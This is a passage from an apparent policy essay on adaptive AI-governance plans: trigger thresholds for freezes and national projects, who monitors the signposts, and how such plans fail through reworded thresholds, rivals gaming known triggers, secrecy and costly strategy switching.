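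The plan requires more evidence for steps that are harder to reverse. The freeze ends after 90 days, so a false alarm delays progress by about three months. A national project is much harder to abandon, so it requires two assessments. Wider access is even harder to undo, so the third row requires a full year of good readings. A fuller plan would add rows for a slow takeoff in which offense has the advantage, since the biology row only limits the immediate damage.

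The government also has to decide who monitors each signpost. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, a study of the Dutch flood program, treats who should monitor what, when and for whom as part of the plan. For AI, evaluators working inside the companies could measure research speed, but intelligence agencies would have to estimate how capable China's unreleased models are.

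### How such plans fail

People can rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, redefined it in February 2026 and clarified it in April. Not all such changes are suspicious. The current threshold counts expected acceleration, which makes it easier to reach, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. But the company that has to obey the threshold also controls its wording. One remedy would be to let stricter wording take effect immediately and looser wording only after six months.

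A trigger may also be met when nobody has the authority to act, or when the only person with that authority has reasons not to. Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating. In the sample plan, a president might ignore the first row. Congress could make that harder by having the freeze start automatically after 14 days unless the president gives written reasons for stopping it.

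*Rivals can exploit triggers* they know about. A Chinese company could publish inflated test scores to make the gap look smaller than three months and provoke an American freeze. Similarly, Anthropic has promised to delay when it is clearly ahead, and a competitor could end that delay by convincing Anthropic that the gap was small. The second row of the sample plan is more dangerous. If China knew that a 12-month lead would start an American bid for dominance, it would have a reason to sabotage the leading companies at 11 months.

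Secrecy would reduce these problems, but a secret trigger cannot reassure anyone, and officials can quietly ignore it. The government could publish the first row and show the second only to a few members of Congress. It could also require inspectors to confirm that China had stopped too before extending the freeze beyond 90 days.

Finally, constantly switching strategies can waste more effort than keeping a mediocre one. In the worked example, with even odds on the other two unknowns, cooperative development is best until the chance of a fast takeoff reaches 53 percent. As that chance rises further, the hedge becomes best, then the moratorium, and above 67 percent, strategic advantage. A planner whose estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent over a year could switch strategies three times without completing any.

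A planner should require stronger evidence for a switch when switching has large downsides. Suppose the planner is choosing only between cooperative development and strategic advantage, which score equally at 56 percent. If each switch takes 4 points off the score, the planner should move to strategic advantage only above 66 percent, and move back only below 46 percent.

Waiting for a second test also helps. If a test gives a false alarm one time in five, two independent tests will both do so only one time in 25. But if the second test takes three months, AI time horizons will have grown by almost 80 percent at the current pace. The extra test is worth the wait for a national project that would take years to undo, but probably not for a 90-day freeze.
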